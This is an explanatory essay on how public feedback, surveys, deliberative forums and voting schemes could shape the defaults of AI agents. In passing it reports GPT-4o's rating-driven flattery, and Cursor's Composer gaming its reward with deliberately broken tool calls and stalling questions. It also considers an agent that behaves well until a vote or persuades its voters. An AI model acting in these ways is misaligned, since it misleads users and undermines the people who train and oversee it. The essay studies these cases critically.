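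Ratings can push a model in a direction that nobody asked for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. Complaints spread, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. The following month, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The users who favoured pleasant answers may all have rated them honestly, but OpenAI said the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

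Users' decisions to accept or reject an agent's work can also serve as ratings. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, described how it trains the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. In its example, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. A suggestion with probability p of being accepted therefore scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model does best if it shows only suggestions with a better than 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor reported that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

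In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for its coding agent, Composer, with rewards based on how users responded to its work. Composer learned to produce broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding those runs instead of penalising them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward, but users could easily have mistaken the questions for sensible caution.

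Judging a long run is harder than rating one reply. If the dinner agent's user gives a run a thumbs down, the rating doesn't show whether the agent misread the guests' messages at step 3, chose a bad restaurant at step 11 or paid too much at step 15. If training treats the whole run as bad, it also discourages the steps that went well. Developers can compare many attempts at the same task. They can also have another model grade each step, but then that model's judgment replaces part of the user's.

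Ratings may also come too early or leave out some of the people affected. The user might give a thumbs up on hearing that dinner is on Wednesday, days before a guest with a nut allergy finds nothing safe on the menu. Neither the guests nor the restaurant that lost Friday's booking can rate the agent. A model trained only on users' satisfaction could learn to please users at other people's expense.

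Approvals are especially poor training data, since most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. A developer that counted every approval as a sign of a good action would teach its agent to run more commands like it. Corrections are probably better evidence, because people seldom write one unless something is wrong.

### Complaints and their effects

Some complaints change a product within days. Replit began separating test data from live data the same weekend that Jason Lemkin publicly described losing his database. Matt Robb says Meta promised to explain Muse's permissions more clearly after his story about the keyboard. Both men had an audience, though, so their cases are weak evidence of what happens to complaints the public never sees.

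OpenAI lists public feedback as a regular source of changes to its Model Spec, along with problems its staff find, changes in its policies, and new capabilities or products. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI attributes many revisions since 2024 to feedback forms, published criticism and organised consultations.

A published document also makes complaints more precise, because it helps people tell whether a behaviour is a fault or a policy. An agent that exceeds the $4,000 cap on a business trip has broken the Spec, and the user can report a fault. But if a user has asked the agent to prevent chocolate cake orders, and it orders one after checking with them once, it has followed the Spec, so the user has to argue for a different rule.

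Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?* (2026) reports a proposal from Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, to let the public file bug reports about AI systems. He fears that if only a small set of approved organisations may evaluate models, they will miss problems that other people would notice. To give companies a reason to respond, the government could exempt them from liability for a reported problem that they fix within 60 days.

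Unlike ratings, such a system would give people a deadline. It would also need people to sort the reports, which could be a lot of work, as the curl project's experience with AI-generated security reports suggests. The exemption would need limits. If it covered harm that had already happened, a company could fix the fault in its agent and owe nothing to the person whose files the agent had deleted.

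Users can test whether a default has changed, although they can't trace the effect of their own rating, because developers combine it with many others and change several things at once. Someone who wants the dinner agent to ask before paying deposits can use a test account to give it the same booking in 20 fresh sessions before an update and 20 after. The sessions should contain no standing instructions or saved memories, which might hide the default. If the agent asks in 12 of the 20 sessions before the update and 16 afterwards, chance could easily explain the difference. A larger difference would show that the product's behaviour has changed, but not that anyone's complaint was the cause or that the model itself is different, since the company may have changed only the harness.

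### Asking a sample of the public

Ratings come from users who choose to give them, while a consultation can select its participants and ask them directly about rules. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) gives an early example, the 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI system and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. It showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's own principles and did about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

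OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, and a third were in the United States. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, with four possible responses to each. Participants ranked the responses, explained their choices and wrote their own criteria for a good answer. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Model Spec.

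To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model apply the Spec to rank the same responses. The model agreed with people about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, guessing would score 50%, so 80% is well above chance but far from unanimity. The figure also depends on how one model read the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training included human preference data, so the model may sometimes have agreed with participants for reasons that have little to do with the Spec's text.

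Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about what the model should be willing to say, particularly on politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In the automated method, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Spec, and the ranker tested which of them brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every response from a much larger group.

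The company's reviewers adopted some proposals for the next edition of the Spec, deferred others and rejected the rest. They were reluctant to allow political content tailored to particular audiences or erotica for adults. OpenAI was concerned that permissive rules could allow mass manipulation, and that participants had judged sexual content without considering children's safety or emotional dependence. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

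The survey was also about chat replies. People can compare four replies, but four versions of a twenty-step run would be much harder to judge, and which one is best might depend on a payment or a deletion halfway through. A developer that wants the public's views on agents therefore needs to ask about rules for how agents should act, and give people time to learn what an agent does.

### What 503 people wanted from agents

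In *People Shaping AI*, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab describes a forum on AI agents that it held in November 2025 with 503 people from the United States and India. The lab collaborated with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. It used deliberative polling, in which a representative sample of people answers a survey, reads briefing material, discusses proposals in small groups and questions experts, then answers the survey again. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing material for balance.

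Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to these uses if the agent protected their privacy and needed their approval to finalise an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. In both countries they liked agents that adapt to local culture, but wanted agents to ask about their customs instead of inferring them from their location or language.

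Both summaries report where opinion ended up, not how far it moved. A sister forum run by Meta and the lab in the same month gives some idea of the movement. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on 319 Americans who discussed AI glasses, which can record what the wearer sees:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | No opinion before | No opinion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses decide by themselves what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | 13.3% | 3.9% |
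| The glasses choose what to capture but ask permission first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 14.9% | 4.4% |
| The glasses capture only what the wearer tells them to | 72.5% | 85.5% | 10.0% | 1.9% |

Much of this shift probably came from undecided people forming an opinion. Opposition to fully automatic capture changed most, rising from 54.7% to 72.7%. Asking permission was a distant second choice, and its average rating hardly changed. Glasses are a special case, since telling a camera to record takes one gesture, while an agent that waited for an instruction at every step would be of little use. But the result suggests that people see a permission prompt as a compromise rather than full control.

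The participants also discussed who should make the rules. After deliberation, 80.4% thought workplaces and schools should decide how people use the glasses there, up from 62.7%. For use in public, 67.9% wanted people to decide for themselves, 38.9% supported government rules and only 23.9% supported rules set by companies. (They could support more than one.)

Deliberation also tends to make people more positive about AI. The lab's report compares ten national samples from three of Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025. In every sample, the share of people who saw AI as a benefit in their own lives rose after deliberation, by between 1.1 and 11.8 percentage points. People may have learned about uses they hadn't known of, or company involvement may have influenced which uses they discussed. Either way, a company benefits from such an event even if it doesn't change its product.

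The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports on a survey of more than a thousand people that fed into the agents forum. About eight in ten respondents similarly wanted agents to ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this made the agents slower. Among people who used AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it made an error. Three-quarters of respondents thought automatic refunds for AI-caused financial mistakes were very important.

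These answers can be reconciled with the behaviour of Claude Code users, who approve nearly every permission prompt. The survey asked about money, medicine and family logistics, while a programmer may face dozens of prompts a day about ordinary files. Someone who has never answered that many prompts also has little reason to think about the effort involved.

Neither Stanford nor Meta names a product that changed because of the forum. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underscored the importance of areas her company already focused on. Meta's Muse, released ten months later, asks before taking some actions by default, as participants wanted. But many agents already did this before the forum, so Muse's default can't be credited to the forum.

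### Successors in 2026

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a second industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies. In the meantime, it scheduled an invitation-only symposium for July. The lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* describes the symposium as a meeting of industry leaders and experts on trust, public knowledge and the obstacles to adopting AI. Such a meeting may produce useful guidelines, but it can't replace consulting a representative sample of the public, and a discussion of how to get people to adopt agents starts from the companies' point of view.

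Deliberation takes hours of each participant's time, which limits how many decisions it can cover. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tested using AI agents to represent people and deliberate on policy for them. Such agents could also discuss matters that rely on private information, which a company can't easily show to the public. In a study with 746 people, participants preferred this to giving their views to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part themselves. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation.

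The agents moved policies towards the views of the people they represented, but agents instructed to be wordier or less cooperative had more influence. People who know how to write such instructions would therefore gain an advantage unrelated to the quality of their arguments. If everyone wrote them, the outcome would depend on whose agent was most stubborn. Prabhu recommends using the agents to amplify human input, not replace it.

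Communities can also consult their members about agents they deploy themselves. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly of 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County in Washington State, who discussed how their local government should use AI. Over three weekends they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Such an assembly can't change how a model behaves everywhere, but the county decides which systems to buy and how to configure them. Residents can also question the county's leaders and vote them out.

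### Who keeps the final say

Three things matter in judging any of these exercises: who took part, who made the decision, and whether the AI then measurably behaved differently.

| Process | Who took part | Who decided | Measured change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings used for GPT-4o, 2025 | ChatGPT users who chose to rate replies | OpenAI | More flattery, which OpenAI then withdrew |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic | Less bias in an experimental model |
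| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries | OpenAI | None reported, though OpenAI adopted changes to the Spec |
| Stanford agents forum, 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | Each company separately | None reported |

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were the least representative form of input, but they had the clearest effect on a product in use because they went straight into training. The considered opinions of 503 people were published in a report. This doesn't make ratings the better method, since they contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, but it shows how much the effect of public input depends on whether a company has a routine for acting on it.

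Developers have reasons for keeping the final say. OpenAI points out that its participants judged single responses without weighing one principle against another, and that its reviewers must consider risks that such a survey doesn't reveal. The company is less likely to accept public proposals for rules high in the Spec's order of authority, where a mistake could do the most damage. A majority might also support a default that harms a small group, and a thousand people can't foresee how someone will abuse a permissive rule.

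Siu, who helps run the Stanford forums, argues that voluntary experiments aren't enough, because competition and blind spots lead even well-meaning companies to put speed ahead of what users want. The public then learns about bad rules from investigative reporters. Rose adds in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that Americans want action on AI but trust neither the government nor technology executives to manage it. He works for IBM and writes in a personal capacity.

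The developers' case for expert review is convincing for dangerous capabilities, where a mistaken public vote could cause irreparable harm. It is much weaker for ordinary defaults, such as whether an agent asks before it spends $80, because people have direct experience of such choices and a bad one is easy to reverse. The need for expert review also doesn't explain why the company should choose the questions. OpenAI selected the prompts in its survey, so participants couldn't raise a problem that none of the prompts touched on.

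A company could keep its veto and still be much more accountable by letting participants add questions, publishing its answer to every proposal with reasons, and testing its models on the same cases before and after a change. OpenAI has already published the survey data and a set of tests for compliance with the Spec, so outside researchers could check whether newer models give answers closer to those participants preferred, at least on the survey prompts.

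OpenAI accepts that for some questions no single default will satisfy everyone, and mentions the possibility of several sets of defaults based on different values. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that communities should be able to customise AI systems, with many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. Customisation would suit a religious community that wants different answers from those its neighbours want. It would do less for people affected by someone else's agent, who would have to live with whichever defaults the agent's user had picked.

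### Making public choices binding

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes using the US government's buying power to give citizens a say in the constitutions of AI models. After three months of training, a council of 100 randomly selected citizens would serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions from drafts by companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. A federal agency would evaluate how models trained on each constitution performed. Companies could ignore the council's choice, but then couldn't sell to federal customers who required it.

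The council would have a real decision to make, and companies would have a financial reason to accept it. But someone would have to train models on the competing drafts before the agency could compare them, which is expensive. Since a trained model's behaviour can differ from the text of its constitution, the contracts should also require tests of the finished models. Otherwise, a company that promised to adopt a constitution but trained its model badly would still qualify.

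Any such body also needs a rule for combining its members' opinions, and that rule can decide the outcome. Suppose 100 people choose a default for deposits. Forty want the agent never to ask, 35 want it to ask above $50, and 25 want it to ask every time. If the option with the most votes wins, the agent never asks, although 60 people wanted some check. In two-way votes, the $50 rule beats "never ask" by 60 to 40, because those who want the agent to ask every time prefer the $50 rule to no questions at all. It also beats "always ask" by 75 to 25.

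Social choice theory studies rules that turn people's preferences into a collective result, such as voting rules. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI development in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They treat a deployed system as a voting rule so that researchers can test it against standard criteria. One common criterion is that extra support for an option should never make it lose. A system fails this test if more users ask it to check with them before making payments and the next version checks less often.

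Bachmann and colleagues also identify decisions on which people could have a say before a system is finished, starting with whether to build it at all. Later decisions include which data to collect, how to label them, which type of model to use and what to reward in training. Most people have no view on model types, but they may care about consequences such as energy use, and organisations with technical staff could represent them. The paper offers a way to compare methods of collective control, but does not propose a particular method or test one on people.

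*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that a defined community decide at regular intervals whether an agent may run, with the decision controlling how much computing power the agent gets. One example of such a community is an open-source project that runs its own agent to maintain its code.

1. Each verified member has an amount of a special currency and can spend it for the agent or against it.
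2. The system takes the square root of every contribution, adds up the roots on each side and squares the two totals. This gives more weight to the number of people than to the amount each one spends.
3. The agent may start only if the supporting side reaches a minimum and leads the opposing side by a set margin. A running agent may continue with a smaller lead, so that small shifts in opinion don't keep switching it on and off.
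4. If the agent passes, it receives a budget of computing power that grows with its lead, up to a safety limit that no vote can raise.
5. The budget takes the form of a signed licence with an expiry date. The chip checks the licence and stops running the agent when the budget or the time runs out.

In the paper's example, five supporters spend 4 units each, 20 in total, and one objector spends 36. Each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of what its members spent. The supporters score (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100 and the objector scores 6² = 36, so the supporters lead by 64 despite spending less.

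Suppose the agent needs a lead of 40 to start and 20 to continue, and it has started. If a second objector then spends 4, the opposing side scores (6 + 2)² = 64 and the lead falls to 36. The agent may continue, though it could not have started with that lead. If the second objector spends 9 instead, the opposing side scores (6 + 3)² = 81, the lead falls to 19 and the agent stops.

Money has less influence under this method, but the first objector could still match all five supporters by spending 100 units. Chandra and colleagues therefore go too far in describing the method as filtering out wealth. The method also depends on each member having just one account. If the same objector spread the 36 units over four accounts, 9 in each, the opposing side would score (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)² = 144 and beat the supporters.

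A company has little reason to give outsiders a switch for its product. The paper therefore predicts that the system will appear where a regulator requires it, where a community owns the agent, or in a simpler form inside an AI laboratory. The system also gives the operator some protection. The operator deposits a bond and loses it if the agent causes confirmed harm, but owes nothing more as long as the agent stays within its authorised limits. The money goes to people who were harmed and had already spent currency against the agent. It doesn't go to anyone who was harmed without having objected first, such as the stranger who lost a place on the gym's waitlist and had no idea that the agent existed.

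The method suits an agent with a clearly defined community, in which some people benefit and others object. The agent should run repeatedly and do no irreversible harm. Reducing its computing power should reduce its impact, and outsiders must be able to confirm what happened. Chandra and colleagues rate agents that manage a power grid, a shared laboratory or an open-source project as strong candidates. Content moderation is a weaker candidate, because people will dispute whether a decision did harm. Personal assistants don't fit, since each serves one person. The method wouldn't have helped matplotlib against the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, because a stranger ran that agent on computers the project didn't control.

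The biggest unsolved problem is that an agent might influence the people who vote on it. It could behave well until the vote, or persuade members that its critics are unreasonable. Chandra and colleagues bar the agent from holding currency and tie payments to confirmed results instead of opinion, but they acknowledge that this doesn't solve the problem.

The proposal is a mathematical model, and no community appears to have tried it. The chips it relies on exist only as prototypes, but an open-source project could test the voting without them by having its own server cut off the agent's budget. Such a trial could show whether members keep voting after the first few rounds and whether the agent works better when they can stop it.
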